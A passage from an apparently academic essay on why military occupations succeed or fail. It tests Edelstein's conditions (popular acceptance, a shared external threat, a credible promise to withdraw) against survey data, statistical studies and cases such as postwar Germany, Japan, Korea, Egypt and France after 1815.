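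The surveys also give Hechter some support. In March 1946, only one respondent in eleven wanted Germans to take over the main responsibility for removing Nazis from public life. The most common reason for opposing this was that the Americans would be more impartial. Some of these people may only have wanted someone else to do an unpopular job, but they still saw foreignness as an advantage in a judge, much as the Genoese had when they hired their podestà.

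Opinion also changed with conditions. According to an OMGUS trend report, confidence in American efforts to rebuild the country fell from 70 percent in 1945 to 44 percent in 1947, then recovered to 55 percent in January 1948, possibly because of the Marshall Plan. In late 1945, 93 percent thought officials were running the rationing system fairly, but by January 1948 the share had fallen to 64 percent. Edelstein and Hechter would both expect approval to follow performance.

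Germans became hungrier and less satisfied between 1945 and 1947, but no insurgency resulted. Deterrence does not easily explain this, because the American force in Germany was also shrinking fast, from about 1.6 million at the surrender to roughly 200,000 by the end of 1946.

The surveys only partly support Edelstein's claim that defeat discredits the old regime. Just 12 percent of respondents said they had trusted Hitler until the end of the war, and in October 1946, 72 percent said they would have liked to see him on trial. But in 1947 an average of 52 percent told OMGUS that National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out, slightly more than in 1945. Defeat had discredited the leaders much more than their ideas. Discrediting the leaders may be enough for an occupier, since a population without leaders to rally round can't easily organise a resistance.

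People may not answer honestly when the army that governs them is asking the questions. Over a third of respondents claimed never to have trusted Hitler, and some of them were surely misrepresenting their past. OMGUS tested for this in West Berlin in November 1948 by putting the same questions to two samples, with one set of interviewers saying they worked for the military government and the other saying they came from a German polling institute. On a third of the questions, the answers differed by more than chance would explain, by an average of eleven percentage points. Leo Crespi, who ran the surveys, suggested allowing a margin of about ten points on sensitive questions. Subtracting ten points from the 62 percent who denied that the occupation was a humiliation still leaves a bare majority.

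Terrified people would also have been unlikely to tell the occupier's own interviewers that Nazism was a good idea, so by the time of the surveys, fear was probably not the main thing keeping most Germans from resisting. But the first survey began on 26 October 1945, more than five months after the surrender, and Willard-Foster's argument is mainly about the start of the occupation. The surveys don't show how Germans felt that summer, and they didn't cover Japan.

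The two explanations may also apply to different people. The American zone had more than 16 million inhabitants, so the 30 percent of adults who felt humiliated numbered a few million, far more than an insurgency needs. Quite possibly, most Germans accepted the occupation and the threat of force restrained the minority who did not. If so, acceptance left far fewer people to deter, but deterrence was still necessary.

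Few Germans seem to have believed that the Americans were entitled to rule them. In August 1948, 70 percent of respondents in the American zone favoured setting up a provisional government for western Germany, most often because they thought Germany needed its own government. When the Soviet Union proposed that all four occupying powers withdraw, 39 percent liked the idea and 49 percent distrusted it, largely because it came from the Soviets.

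## A shared external threat

Many Germans distrusted the Soviet proposal, which suggests that fear of a third country can make foreign troops easier to tolerate. Edelstein's second condition for success, a shared external threat, builds on this idea. It means an outside danger to the occupied territory that both occupier and occupied recognise.

### How a common enemy could help

Edelstein thinks a shared external threat makes both sides more willing to accept the years of occupation that success requires. People who fear a neighbour set aside their wish for independence in exchange for protection. The occupier fears the same neighbour, so it has a reason to keep paying for troops that its own voters would rather bring home.

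The argument rests on four premises:

- People in the territory believe that an outside power might attack them or take them over.
- The occupier fears the same power.
- The occupier considers the territory important enough to stay and defend.
- Most of the population would rather have protection now than independence now.

In Egypt, the occupier and the occupied feared different things. Britain worried that France would take control of the Suez Canal. The Egyptians wanted to be free of all Europeans, so British protection against the French was worth little to them.

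Edelstein uses Haiti as an example of an occupier losing interest. The United States occupied the country in 1915, partly to keep Germany away from the approaches to the Panama Canal, and left in 1934, when no threat justified staying and conditions were getting worse. But Germany's defeat in 1918 had removed that danger sixteen years before the Americans left. Edelstein says that American investments in Haiti helped prolong the occupation, so an occupier can evidently stay a long time without an enemy to guard against.

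### The count

The table sorts Edelstein's twenty-four cases by the kind of threat the territory faced.

| Threat | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared external threat | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| No shared threat | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Internal threat | 0 | 1 | 5 |

He calls this the "starkest pattern" in his study. The only full success without a shared external threat was France after 1815, where the occupiers' promise to leave was unusually believable. All seven occupations that had such a threat began between 1943 and 1945, so they had much else in common, and the count alone can't show that the threat was the cause.

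The middle row includes cases in which only the occupier feared an external threat. Israel held the West Bank and Gaza partly to protect itself from neighbouring Arab states, but the Palestinians did not look to Israel for protection from those states.

Italy is the clearest example of this argument. When the Allied occupation began in 1943, the German army still held most of the country, and the new Italian government wanted the Germans out as much as the Allies did.

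The threat also seems to have mattered more than the need for help, which seldom brought success on its own. In the Ryukyus and the two halves of Korea, where there was a threat but people needed little or no help, two occupations succeeded and one was mixed. With so few cases, though, judging one differently would make the contrast less clear, and North Korea may not belong among them because it isn't obvious which outside power ordinary North Koreans feared. Marcum describes how the most popular politician there, Cho Man-sik, was jailed after he refused to accept Soviet terms, so coercion probably explains part of the outcome.

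### West Berlin and the western zones

Berlin allows a comparison between people who lived close to the threat and those who lived further away. The western sectors of the city lay deep inside the Soviet zone. From June 1948 to May 1949 the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways into them, and American and British aircraft flew in food and coal.

John McCloy, the senior American official in West Germany from 1949 to 1952, later recalled that in Berlin "we could do no wrong", while in the American zone "we were apt to be criticized". Both populations had been through the same defeat and had the same occupier. The most obvious difference was that Berliners lived closer to the Soviet army.

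This is one official's recollection, and Berliners had another reason to like the Americans, who had kept them fed for most of a year. The two reasons are hard to separate because the Americans protected the city through the airlift. Germans in the zone criticised the Americans but did not take up arms, so living closer to the threat seems to have made people warmer towards the occupier without making much difference to resistance.

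People in the zone were afraid too. *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–47)* (Merritt and Merritt, 1970) reports that about one person in three was troubled by rumours, and that the most common rumour was of a coming war with the Soviet Union. *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–49)* (German History in Documents and Images) reports that by early 1949 most respondents expected another world war in the medium term, and a large majority supported the Allied commitment to Berlin. These answers fit Edelstein's account, but people who expect a war may also worry that foreign bases will attract an attack.

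American aid is a rival explanation, since confidence recovered in the OMGUS surveys only after the United States announced the Marshall Plan. But the Americans offered that aid partly because they feared Soviet influence in Europe. The threat may therefore have won over Germans indirectly, by making the occupier more generous.

### Japan and the reverse course

Yoshida wrote in his memoirs that Japan's own communists were too weak to seize power. He feared instead that Soviet troops would land on Hokkaido, the northernmost main island, and turn it into "another East Germany or North Korea". He thought the Japanese should be grateful to General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, for preventing that, if for nothing else.

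Yoshida was a conservative, and the Cold War made many other Japanese less fond of the Americans. At first the Americans mainly aimed to disarm Japan and make it democratic. From 1947 American officials increasingly saw Japan as a future ally against the Soviet Union. In what historians call the reverse course, they turned to rebuilding its industry, began purges of communists, and later pressed it to rearm. By 1950 the prospect of a "re-armed and militant Japan" no longer alarmed American officials, according to a State Department history quoted in *Pearl Harbor and the myth of the permanent enemy* (Averre, 2026).

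Dower writes that until 1947, leftists as well as liberals in Japan commonly saw the American troops as an army of liberation. Many became disillusioned when the policy changed. According to a University of Pittsburgh essay, most writers think the first two years of the occupation benefited Japan, while many think the policy change, known as the reverse course, obstructed the growth of real democracy there.

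Japanese acceptance of the occupation seems to have fallen after 1947, when it should have risen if fear of the Soviet Union were its main source. Edelstein knows this and argues that the occupation survived the disappointment because of the shared sense of threat, the new constitution and Japan's industrial resources. He may be right, but on this account the threat had also helped to cause the disappointment.

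The Japanese also grew impatient with the occupation despite the threat. In a May 1949 report cited by Marcum, the State Department warned that the occupation was approaching "the point of diminishing returns" and that the population was growing restless. When the American negotiator John Foster Dulles met opposition leaders in June 1950, many of them wanted all American forces to leave and opposed rearmament.

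Yoshida and the Americans agreed about the danger but disagreed about how much Japan should rearm to meet it. In the peace talks of early 1951, the Americans wanted Japan to build an army that would eventually have 300,000 to 350,000 men. Yoshida thought this would damage the economy and might bring the militarists back to power. He also worried that the Americans would ask for Japanese troops in Korea. He finally offered a force of 50,000 and insisted on keeping the offer secret. Dulles considered this too little to justify a formal promise to defend Japan, and the security treaty signed that year did not contain one. According to Averre, the United States made that commitment in a revised treaty in 1960.

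Edelstein describes a population that postpones independence to gain protection. Yoshida wanted independence and protection at once, and largely got them in 1952, when the occupation ended and the American troops stayed. A shared threat may therefore help turn an occupation into an alliance as much as it helps prolong it.

### South Korea

South Korea faced a real threat. The Soviet army held the north until 1948, and North Korea invaded in June 1950. But during the American occupation, most southerners were more concerned with unity and independence, which *The Situation in Korea*, a report by the CIA's forerunner, the Central Intelligence Group, described as Koreans' dominant aspirations.

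In December 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in Moscow on a trusteeship, under which foreign powers would supervise Korea for up to five years before it became independent. Benninghoff (1946), the American political adviser in Korea, reported the following month that the nationalist and democratic parties still strongly opposed the plan, although they had stopped publicly calling for non-cooperation with the military government. One would expect these parties to value American protection most.

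In a December 1946 message (State Department, 1946), Syngman Rhee complained that he had failed to persuade the American military government that the communist leaders only wanted power. He added that Koreans could no longer expect to gain independence by waiting patiently. In a message that MacArthur (1947) forwarded to Washington in July 1947, General John Hodge, the American commander in Korea, wrote that political unrest was becoming more violent and that the groups opposed to trusteeship were also turning against the Russians.

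Fear of the Soviet Union apparently made these Koreans less patient with the Americans and made them want independence sooner, because the Americans were negotiating Korea's future with Moscow and might agree to give communists a share of power. An occupier that negotiates with the common enemy can lose the trust of the people who fear that enemy most.

Edelstein thinks the South Korean leaders whom the United States supported agreed with it about the Soviet danger, partly from conviction and partly to keep its support. The public was more sceptical, both of the Americans and of the conservatives they backed. He still codes South Korea as having a shared external threat, because many political leaders agreed with Washington.

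That coding treats the leaders' view of the threat as everyone's. If we went by public opinion instead, South Korea would move to the row without a shared threat, and all the remaining cases with a shared threat would be full successes, which would strengthen his pattern. But we would then have to use public opinion for North Korea and the Ryukyus too, where we have little evidence of what ordinary people feared.

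American commitment was weak too. In a 1975 dissertation, Chung argues that the United States had no positive national interest in Korea between 1945 and 1948. American planners thought they could defend Japan more cheaply from the air and sea than with an army in Korea, and the last combat troops left in 1949. The firm alliance came after North Korea invaded in 1950, once ordinary South Koreans had reason to fear the North and the United States had decided to fight for the South.

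### Threats from inside

Of the six occupations in which the main threat came from within the territory, five failed and one, the British mandate in Palestine, had mixed results.

A foreign invader threatens nearly everyone in a territory, so nearly everyone gains if the occupier keeps it out. When the threat comes from another group inside the territory, protecting one side usually means restraining the other, which gives the restrained group a new reason to fight the occupier. In Palestine, for example, Britain could not satisfy both a Jewish population that wanted a national home and an Arab population that feared becoming a minority.

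Edelstein thinks an occupation can survive an internal threat only if the rival groups all see some value in staying together under the occupier's protection, and the occupier believes that a break-up would endanger its own security. This is harder when a neighbouring state claims land where its ethnic kin live, because those people may prefer to join it and will then see the occupier's protection as an obstacle.

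Cambodia under Vietnamese occupation, from 1979 to 1989, doesn't fit this reasoning very well. The threat was internal. The Khmer Rouge government had caused the deaths of well over a million Cambodians, and many people had good reason to want Vietnamese troops to keep it from returning to power. Edelstein estimates that Vietnam had about 180,000 troops there. He counts the occupation as a failure because the fighting continued and a UN mission eventually had to stabilise the country. Widely shared fear of an internal enemy can apparently help an occupier stay, even if it doesn't bring peace.

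The category is also partly circular. In the Philippines, the groups that threatened internal order included the insurgents fighting the Americans. Armed resistance to the occupier is both a sign of internal division and part of what Edelstein means by a failing occupation, so the two are somewhat associated by definition.

### Calm before the Cold War

Germany and Japan saw little resistance from 1945, but the Cold War took clear shape only in 1947. People did not yet feel that threat in the first months of occupation, so it cannot explain why they did not resist then. Their exhaustion and the size of the occupying armies are better explanations.

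This objection has more force for Japan than for Germany. Soviet troops were in eastern Germany from the start, and Edelstein notes that they did little to win over the people they ruled. Germans in the western zones could therefore compare the two armies even before relations between the occupying powers broke down. In Japan, the Americans were most popular before the Soviet threat came to dominate American policy.

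The threat better explains why the Americans stayed. According to Edelstein, they first expected the occupation of Japan to take no more than two or three years, but it lasted almost seven. Marcum writes that they abandoned a peace conference in 1947 because Japan's unstable finances would have left it exposed to communism. Without the Cold War, they might have gone home in 1947 or 1948 and left the Japanese to deal with the economic crisis. We can't know whether Japan would then have become a stable ally.

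### Whether the threat has to be real

Yoshida's gratitude may have been misplaced. Edelstein cites Dower's view that Stalin had in effect left Japan to the Americans and was concentrating on Central and Eastern Europe.

Still, the fear had some basis. Soviet forces attacked Japanese troops in the Kuril Islands, north of Hokkaido, on 18 August 1945, three days after Japan announced its surrender. That same day, President Truman approved a plan that avoided dividing Japan among the Allies, according to a chronology by the National Diet Library in Tokyo. Stalin had just asked to occupy northern Hokkaido, and Truman refused. If Stalin later lost interest, one reason may have been that American forces were already in Japan.

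People's beliefs about the threat probably mattered more than Stalin's intentions. A Japanese prime minister stayed on the Americans' side partly because he feared a threat that may have faded after 1945. The threat to South Korea turned out to be real, but it did little to help the occupation because much of the public did not yet take it seriously.

This gives an occupier a reason to exaggerate the threat. Its local allies may have the same reason, as some of Rhee's colleagues did. The occupied can also exploit the occupier's fears. In the spring of 1948 Japanese officials warned the Americans of an imminent communist danger in the hope of getting more aid, a tactic the historian Yoneyuki Sugita calls "intimidation by the weak". Marcum adds that some Japanese officials did not think communism endangered their country at all and were more worried that Washington would stop the aid.

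An exaggerated threat can still influence people for a while, but it is a poor basis for a long occupation. If the enemy never arrives, people will start to wonder why the troops are still there. Once they distrust their rulers, they may also ignore a true warning.

For some people, the occupier is the greater danger. Edelstein acknowledges this, and his own cases include an example, Soviet-held eastern Austria. A protector can also create new risks. Yoshida wanted American protection but feared that an alliance would draw Japanese soldiers into the Korean War. An external threat helps an occupier only if people fear the outside power more than they fear the occupier and the trouble the occupier may bring.

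### Marcum's test

Marcum's larger data set includes a measure of international threat, but it may not offer an independent test. For each occupation, he looked for established rivals of the occupier that were close enough to interfere. He then read histories to see whether the occupier regarded any of them as a threat to its interests there. For example, he counts Japan as a threat to the Americans in the Philippines, but not Britain in Cuba, despite its Caribbean colonies.

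He included this measure in four versions of a statistical model of success, each covering 134 occupations. In all four, occupations that faced a threat were somewhat less likely to succeed after he controlled for other factors, such as the occupier's strategy and whether there was an insurgency. None of these results was statistically significant, and the estimates were so imprecise that a threat could have no effect or even help somewhat.

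This seems to contradict Edelstein, and Marcum presents it that way, but Marcum measured only what the occupier feared. An enemy of the occupier may be the population's best chance of liberation. By Marcum's rule, Britain would count as a threat to Germany's hold on Norway during the Second World War, although most Norwegians hoped the British would win.

An outside power can encourage resistance to an occupation without planning to invade, as the United States did in Peru. Chile occupied Peru in 1881 and demanded territory. The United States told the Chileans that they could demand land only if Peru could not pay an indemnity. President Francisco García Calderón, whom a Chilean-sponsored assembly had chosen, then held out, hoping for American support, and the Chileans arrested him.

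Marcum acknowledges that Edelstein's argument is about fears that the occupier and the population share. He explains that historical records seldom reveal what an occupied population thought, and that local leaders are a poor guide because occupiers tend to promote those who share their fears. He is right, and the same problem affects Edelstein's coding. Marcum's result gives reason to doubt that occupiers do better merely because they have a dangerous rival nearby, but it does not test whether they do better when the population also fears that rival.

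## The length of an occupation and the promise to leave

In Edelstein's account, a shared threat matters mostly because it gives the occupier more time. Most occupiers on his list had no such threat and needed another way to persuade people to tolerate foreign troops for years. His third condition for success is a credible guarantee, meaning that the population has reason to believe the occupier's promise to withdraw and hand over power.

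### Why occupations need time and run out of it

Occupations usually have to be long to succeed, but Edelstein argues that their length also provokes the nationalism that makes them fail. In the typical failure he describes, the occupier's leaders first underestimate the job, or play down its difficulty to win support at home. Costs then rise and the inhabitants grow more resentful. By then leaving is harder, because the territory depends on the occupier and the occupier has investments to protect there. The government must either leave with its aims unmet, and perhaps have to come back, or stay while the occupation turns into something like colonial rule. Edelstein counts both as failure, and gives Cuba as his example of leaving too soon and Egypt as his example of staying too long.

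### Whether longer occupations do better

Dobbins (2003), in *America's Role in Nation-Building*, summarises the RAND study, which based its five-year minimum on seven American operations, from Germany and Japan in 1945 to Afghanistan. He concludes that "while staying long does not guarantee success, leaving early ensures failure". American troops in Haiti, for example, restored the elected president in 1994 but left on schedule, before democratic institutions were secure.

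This is weak evidence for a five-year rule. Only Germany and Japan were clear successes, and three of the other five operations were still under way. In Somalia, one of the two short operations that failed, the United States withdrew at the first serious resistance, so the early departure was at least as much a result of the failure as a cause of it.

Edelstein's own list doesn't show that longer occupations do better. By the dates he gives, the median success lasted seven years and the median failure twelve. Three of his seven successes, France, Italy and North Korea, each lasted less than five years. He doesn't claim that length is enough for success, and he cites the long American occupations of Haiti and the Dominican Republic in the early twentieth century as failures.

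Marcum finds that longer occupations do slightly worse. With other factors held constant, the predicted chance of success falls from 43.6 percent for an occupation of 25 months to 39.6 percent for one of 97 months, the cutoffs for the shortest and longest quarters of his cases. This is a drop of only four percentage points, which he reports in relative terms as about 9 percent. He argues that occupiers cannot tell whether cooperative local leaders are sincere, so they stay to keep up the pressure, and the costs keep rising while the benefits stay the same.

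Failure may also prolong an occupation, because an occupier can leave once it has what it wanted but may stay and keep trying if it doesn't. In that case, long occupations would have a poor record even if staying longer did no harm. But failure can also shorten an occupation, as it did in Somalia, and many of the failed occupations on Marcum's list ended within a few years because the occupier lost a world war.

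Marcum's estimate of the effect of length has a further problem, because his model controls for whether the occupier faced an insurgency. If long stays help to cause insurgencies, the estimate leaves out the harm they do that way. His figure of four points could therefore be too high or too low, and neither he nor RAND can say what one more year would have done for a particular occupation.

The two findings could both be true. Building a democracy may well take at least five years, and an occupier may still gain nothing by staying for fifteen. Many of the short occupations that Marcum counts as successes had much narrower aims, such as making Persia withdraw from Herat, which didn't require waiting for new institutions to become established.

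### Why people doubt a promise to leave

Any occupier can promise to leave, but its army controls the territory, so the inhabitants usually can't punish it for staying. Its own voters might object to a broken promise, or they might not care much. Even a government that meant to leave may later find reasons to stay.

The occupier also has to promise that the government it leaves behind will be independent, not only that its troops will go. Edelstein argues that great powers put their own interests ahead of the territory's future. Even a democratic occupier will seldom accept an elected leader who threatens those interests, and it may prop up an unpopular one who is friendly. People who see this happening have reason to doubt the promise of independence.

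Britain's occupation of Egypt shows that repeated promises to leave can be unreliable. British forces went in reluctantly in 1882, and Prime Minister William Gladstone declared that an indefinite occupation would go against all his government's principles. By one count that Edelstein cites, British governments announced their intention to leave nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907. British forces did not fully leave until 1954.

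Gladstone may well have meant what he said, but Britain wanted a stable and friendly government in place before it left, and Britain alone decided when Egypt had one. Evelyn Baring, the British consul general, wrote in 1886 that the country was not yet civilised enough "to walk by itself". Four years later he joked that many people arrived in Egypt "with evacuation on the brain" and that all of them had changed their minds.

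British officials feared an unfriendly Egyptian government as well as chaos and European rivals, so they tightened their control when Abbas II, a more nationalist ruler, came to the throne in 1892. They later restricted higher education to slow the growth of nationalism. Egyptians could see that Britain would not let the people most likely to demand its departure govern.

### A worked illustration

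A simple calculation shows how the length of the wait affects how much trust a promise needs. The numbers are invented.

Suppose a population values independence at 100. It can revolt now, with a 0.7 probability of winning, but the fighting would do 40 worth of harm, win or lose. Revolt is worth 0.7 × 100 − 40 = 30. Or the population can wait for the occupier to leave as promised. People value a later benefit less than an immediate one, so suppose each year of waiting reduces the value of independence by a tenth (a yearly discount factor of 0.9). If the occupier breaks its promise, the population gets nothing.

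| What the occupier promises | Value today if the promise is certain | Belief needed to prefer waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Independence after 5 years | 59 | 51% |
| Independence after 10 years | 35 | 86% |
| Independence after 12 years | 28 | No belief is enough |
| Half after 2 years, the rest after 10 | 58 | 52% |

To wait five years for independence rather than revolt, people need to think the occupier is slightly more likely than not to keep its promise to leave. To wait ten years, they need to be nearly sure. Beyond about eleven years, revolt is worth more to them even if they trust the promise completely, because independence is too far away.

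The last row assumes that the occupier hands over half of what people value after two years and the rest after ten, and that it either keeps the whole bargain or none of it. This ten-year occupation needs barely more trust than a five-year one. In practice, the early handover might also make people more willing to believe that the later one will happen.

Fear can keep people from revolting even when they have less trust in the occupier's promise to leave. If the occupier raises the losses from a revolt from 40 to 50, revolt is worth only 20, and people will wait ten years if they are at least 57 percent sure the occupier will keep its promise, down from 86 percent.

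The calculation treats the population as a single decision-maker, although a small minority can start an insurgency. It assigns no value to the years of waiting, although people may receive protection or aid during that time. It also assumes that people cannot revolt later if the occupier breaks its promise to leave. If they could, waiting would be a better option than the calculation suggests.

### Deadlines and local administrators

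Edelstein considers four ways an occupier might make its promise to leave believable. It can set a deadline, govern through local people, hand back power in stages, or bring in partners.

He thinks deadlines are usually either not credible or counterproductive. If nobody can punish the occupier for missing the date, people have little reason to believe it. If they do believe it, armed groups can wait for the troops to leave and then fight. He thinks NATO's one-year deadline in Bosnia, which it later missed, encouraged this. Dobbins adds that deadlines can push occupiers into holding national elections before new parties have had time to organise.

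The Saar, a coal-mining region of Germany that France occupied after the First World War, is a partial exception. The peace settlement put the territory under League of Nations administration until its people voted on their future in 1935. Edelstein rates the guarantee of a vote as credible, and the vote took place on time. A deadline may be easier to believe when the occupier isn't the only one responsible for keeping it. France still didn't get what it wanted, because the Saarlanders chose to rejoin Germany.

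Governing through local people, or indirect rule, might reassure the population that it will one day run its own affairs, but it can also look like a sham. The American marine officer Smedley Butler described a 1918 election in Haiti in which the authorities gave five minutes' notice and lined up 400 people who would vote for the candidate the authorities wanted. Indirect rule succeeded in Japan and failed in Egypt, while direct rule succeeded in West Germany. Edelstein concludes that the choice between direct and indirect rule matters little for the credibility of the promise to leave.

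### Handing back power in stages

He is more hopeful about contingent withdrawal, in which the occupier hands back power in stages and makes each stage depend on the population's cooperation. Armed groups have no fixed date to wait for, and each transfer is evidence that the occupier intends to hand back the rest.

After Italy surrendered in 1943, the Allies returned areas in the south to Italian authorities as the front moved north, provided that Italians helped remove fascists from public life and did not resist the advancing troops. General Julius Holmes, who worked with the military government, saw that this policy let the Allies tell the world they governed only where military operations required it, and showed Italians further north what to expect. The policy also reduced the work of the occupation, so the Allies had a selfish reason to carry it out. It is hard to know how much the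 policy helped, because most Italians wanted the Germans gone anyway.

The Allied occupation of France after Napoleon's final defeat is the better test, since there was no common enemy. According to Haynes's *Making Friends Out of Enemies*, about 1.2 million foreign soldiers controlled 61 French departments in the second half of 1815. Under the peace treaty of that November, the Allies kept only 150,000 soldiers in France, in seven northeastern departments. They could stay for at most five years, according to Infoplease's *Paris, Treaty of*. France also had to pay its indemnity before the troops would leave. Unlike Britain's conditions for leaving Egypt, this was a condition that France could meet and anyone could check.

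The Allies rewarded political conduct too. After the elections of August 1815, ultra-royalists, who were more extreme than the king, held 350 of the 402 seats in the Chamber of Deputies. De Graaf, in *The Allied Machine*, describes how the Allied ministers grew more anxious as the country polarised. The French prime minister, the Duke of Richelieu, faced a huge budget deficit, largely because of the indemnity and the cost of feeding and paying the foreign army, and he asked the Allies to make that army smaller.

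According to Marcum, the Russian ambassador demanded that the king dissolve the Chamber, and the Duke of Wellington, who commanded the occupation, advised that the French political situation had to improve before any troops left. Richelieu gave in, and the king dissolved the Chamber in 1816. Moderates gained seats in the elections that followed, and in 1817 the Allies sent home 30,000 men, a fifth of the army. Marcum regards the episode as pressure on a government with no choice left. It was, but the withdrawal also showed the French that the Allies would reduce the army when they got what they asked for.

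Wellington had his own reasons to want fewer troops in France. He saw that their presence often worsened the unrest they were meant to prevent, and he warned that a single shot fired in Paris could set off a national uprising. In June 1816 someone tried to burn down his house, and in February 1818 a man fired a pistol at him from close range and missed.

The Allied troops left France in November 1818, two years early. The Allies had reduced the remaining reparations, and British and Dutch bankers had lent France the money to pay them. FutureLearn's *The Occupation of France after the Battle of Waterloo* reports that the Allies thought two more years of occupation would make conditions in France worse without making the Allies safer.

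In *Guaranteeing Security*, an essay for the research project Securing Europe, Fighting its Enemies, the historian Christine Haynes gives reasons for the occupation's success besides the promise to leave. The Allies had clear goals, disciplined their troops and left the French government in charge of policing and customs.

Edelstein acknowledges that contingent withdrawal requires each side to trust the other to keep its part of the bargain, which is hard because they have usually just fought a war.

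### Partners and the Rhineland

An occupier can also share the work with other states. This spreads the burden, so its voters may be more patient. It may also make the promise to leave more believable, because partners are unlikely to help the occupier build an empire. In 1815, for example, Prussia wanted to take a large strip of French territory, but Britain, Austria and Russia refused. French people who feared annexation could take some comfort from this rivalry among their occupiers.

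After the First World War, the French prime minister Georges Clemenceau insisted on a joint occupation of the Rhineland, partly to show that France did not mean to keep the territory. The Allies agreed in 1919 to stay for fifteen years. Edelstein rates this promise as credible too, and every occupier did leave ahead of schedule.

The occupation failed anyway because the partners wanted different things. France was determined to stop Germany from becoming a threat again. Britain worried about French ambitions as much as German ones. The Americans were unsure of their purpose and mainly wanted to go home. They left in 1923, the British in 1929, and the last French troops in June 1930.

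The occupations of the Rhineland and of France after 1815 both ended early, but for different reasons. The Allies left France together once they judged that France had met their terms, and they had been building a line of fortresses in the Netherlands and Germany to take over the occupying army's protective role. The occupiers of the Rhineland left one by one as their cooperation broke down. A believable promise to leave can help keep a population calm during the occupation, but it can't make the country peaceful afterwards.

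Nine of the occupations on Edelstein's list involved partners or the backing of an international body. Four succeeded, two had mixed results and three failed. Edelstein doubts that partners can bind a very powerful state, which may stay on without them.

### The count

The table sorts Edelstein's twenty-four cases by how believable he judges the occupier's promise to have been.

| Promise to leave | Success | Mixed | Failure |
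|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly credible | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Not credible | 0 | 2 | 10 |

None of the twelve occupations without a credible promise to leave fully succeeded. Such a promise therefore looks close to necessary, but most of the successes also had a shared external threat. Edelstein identifies contingent withdrawal in six cases (Italy, western Austria, West Germany, Japan, the Ryukyus and North Korea), and all six succeeded. These are also the only successes in which occupier and occupied feared the same outside power. We therefore can't tell from his list whether contingent withdrawal works without a common enemy, unless we add France. The Allies used contingent withdrawal there in practice, although he lists the case only as multilateral.

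We can partly separate the effect of a credible promise to leave from that of a shared external threat by looking at the seventeen occupations without such a threat. Of the six where the promise was at least partly credible, one succeeded, two were mixed and three failed. Of the eleven where it was not credible, one was mixed and ten failed. A credible promise seems to help even without a shared threat, but France is the only full success that supports this.

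Some of the codings are also debatable. Edelstein rates the American promise to leave the Ryukyus as partly credible, though the Americans stayed for twenty-seven years. He gives the same rating to the Soviet promise in North Korea, where the Soviet Union chose the government it left behind. But he rates the American promise in Cuba in 1898 as not credible, even though Congress had renounced any claim to the island by law and the troops left within four years. His reason is that the United States kept the right to intervene, but the Soviet Union limited Korean choices at least as much. Knowing the outcomes may have influenced these codings, as with the need for help.

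### Why occupiers leave

Cuba also shows that an occupier's departure may have little to do with conditions in the territory. President William McKinley said at the start that military government would continue until there was "complete tranquility" and a stable Cuban government. By 1900 his administration had other concerns, including a scandal in the island's postal service, a rebellious Congress, a coming election and the war in the Philippines. American leaders sped up the exit because of these concerns.

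General Leonard Wood, the military governor of Cuba, boasted in 1902 that the Americans had built a republic in little more than three years. They returned in 1906 with 6,000 troops, stayed until 1909, and intervened again in 1912 and 1917. The United States had sincerely promised to leave and kept that promise, but Cuba's political and economic problems remained.

Scholars rarely ask why occupiers withdraw or entrench themselves, according to BISA's conference session *Understanding Territorial Withdrawal* (2023). Koch and Sullivan examined 47 British, French and American military interventions, many of which were not occupations. They found that a leader's approval ratings affect how long an intervention lasts, but that the effect depends on the leader's party. If the same is true of occupations, an occupied population would have to follow the occupier's elections to judge how long the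 troops will stay.

*Concluding Conquest* argues that international conditions, relations between the two sides and the occupier's domestic politics together change what the occupier thinks it gains by staying. Its two main cases are Indonesia's occupation of East Timor and Morocco's of Western Sahara. Both began in 1975, but Indonesia left in 1999 and Morocco is still there. Indonesia had claimed East Timor as its own, so it can't have left to keep a promise made at the start. Occupiers sometimes leave without having promised to, when staying is no longer worth it to them. Considering what an occupier gains by keeping a promise to leave can help people decide whether to believe it.

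## Ruling through local elites and officials

An occupier that stays for years has to collect taxes, run courts and keep the water clean, and it seldom brings enough people to do this itself. Most of its staff don't speak the language, and they don't know who owns which field or whose orders people will follow. So it depends on the compliance of the occupied elite, meaning local politicians, officials and notables. These people have more to gain from an occupation than most of their compatriots, and often more to lose.

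### What each side wants

In a 1972 essay, *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*, the historian Ronald Robinson argued that European powers could hold their colonies cheaply only because local people did most of the governing. Chiefs, landlords, merchants and clerks supplied taxes, order and knowledge of the country. In return they got trade, salaries and support against local rivals. Robinson called this exchange collaboration, without implying treason.

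A local collaborator has to satisfy both the foreign rulers and his own society. He has to ask enough of his society to be useful to the foreigners, but if he asks too much, he loses the local authority that made him useful. The foreigners also make enemies when they choose him, because his rivals are left with nothing. Robinson thought colonial rule ended when the rulers ran out of people willing to work with them.

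He was writing about colonies. An occupier that plans to leave has less to offer the local people who work for it than a colonial power does. A clerk may earn a salary for a few years and then have to live among neighbours who remember what he did. A promise to withdraw can therefore reassure the public but frighten the people who work for the occupier.

Local staff can save an occupier a lot of manpower. According to the historian Tony Judt's *Postwar* (2005), Germany administered France with about 1,500 of its own people and Norway with 806, or roughly one German administrator for every 27,000 French people and one for every 3,700 Norwegians. Including the roughly 6,000 German police Judt counts in France brings the French figure to about one for every 5,300. These figures exclude soldiers. Germany had more than 300,000 troops in Norway by the end of the war, and Norwegian officials were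 aware of the military presence when they took orders from the small number of German civilians.

Roshwald's *Occupied* describes how Germany at first took over the national administrations of western Europe instead of removing them, where the defeated governments' choices allowed it. The economic terms heavily favoured Germany but still gave industrialists, farmers and officials reasons to cooperate. The Nazis offered no such arrangement in much of eastern Europe, where they considered the inhabitants racially unfit for even token self-government.

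Some officials stayed in their posts for reasons other than gain. *Initial Choices and Conditions* recounts that the Dutch government, having seen neighbouring Belgium occupied in the First World War, adopted guidelines in 1937–38 for conduct under an enemy occupation. Civil servants were to stay as long as their work helped the population more than the enemy. That is hard for an official to judge, since the same railway timetable moves both food and troops.

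### Dominating, accommodating and dictating

Robinson explains why occupiers and local elites bargain with each other. Marcum asks how an occupier can get what it wants from the bargain. He uses a principal-agent model, which economists developed for cases where one party, such as an employer, relies on another whose intentions it can't fully observe.

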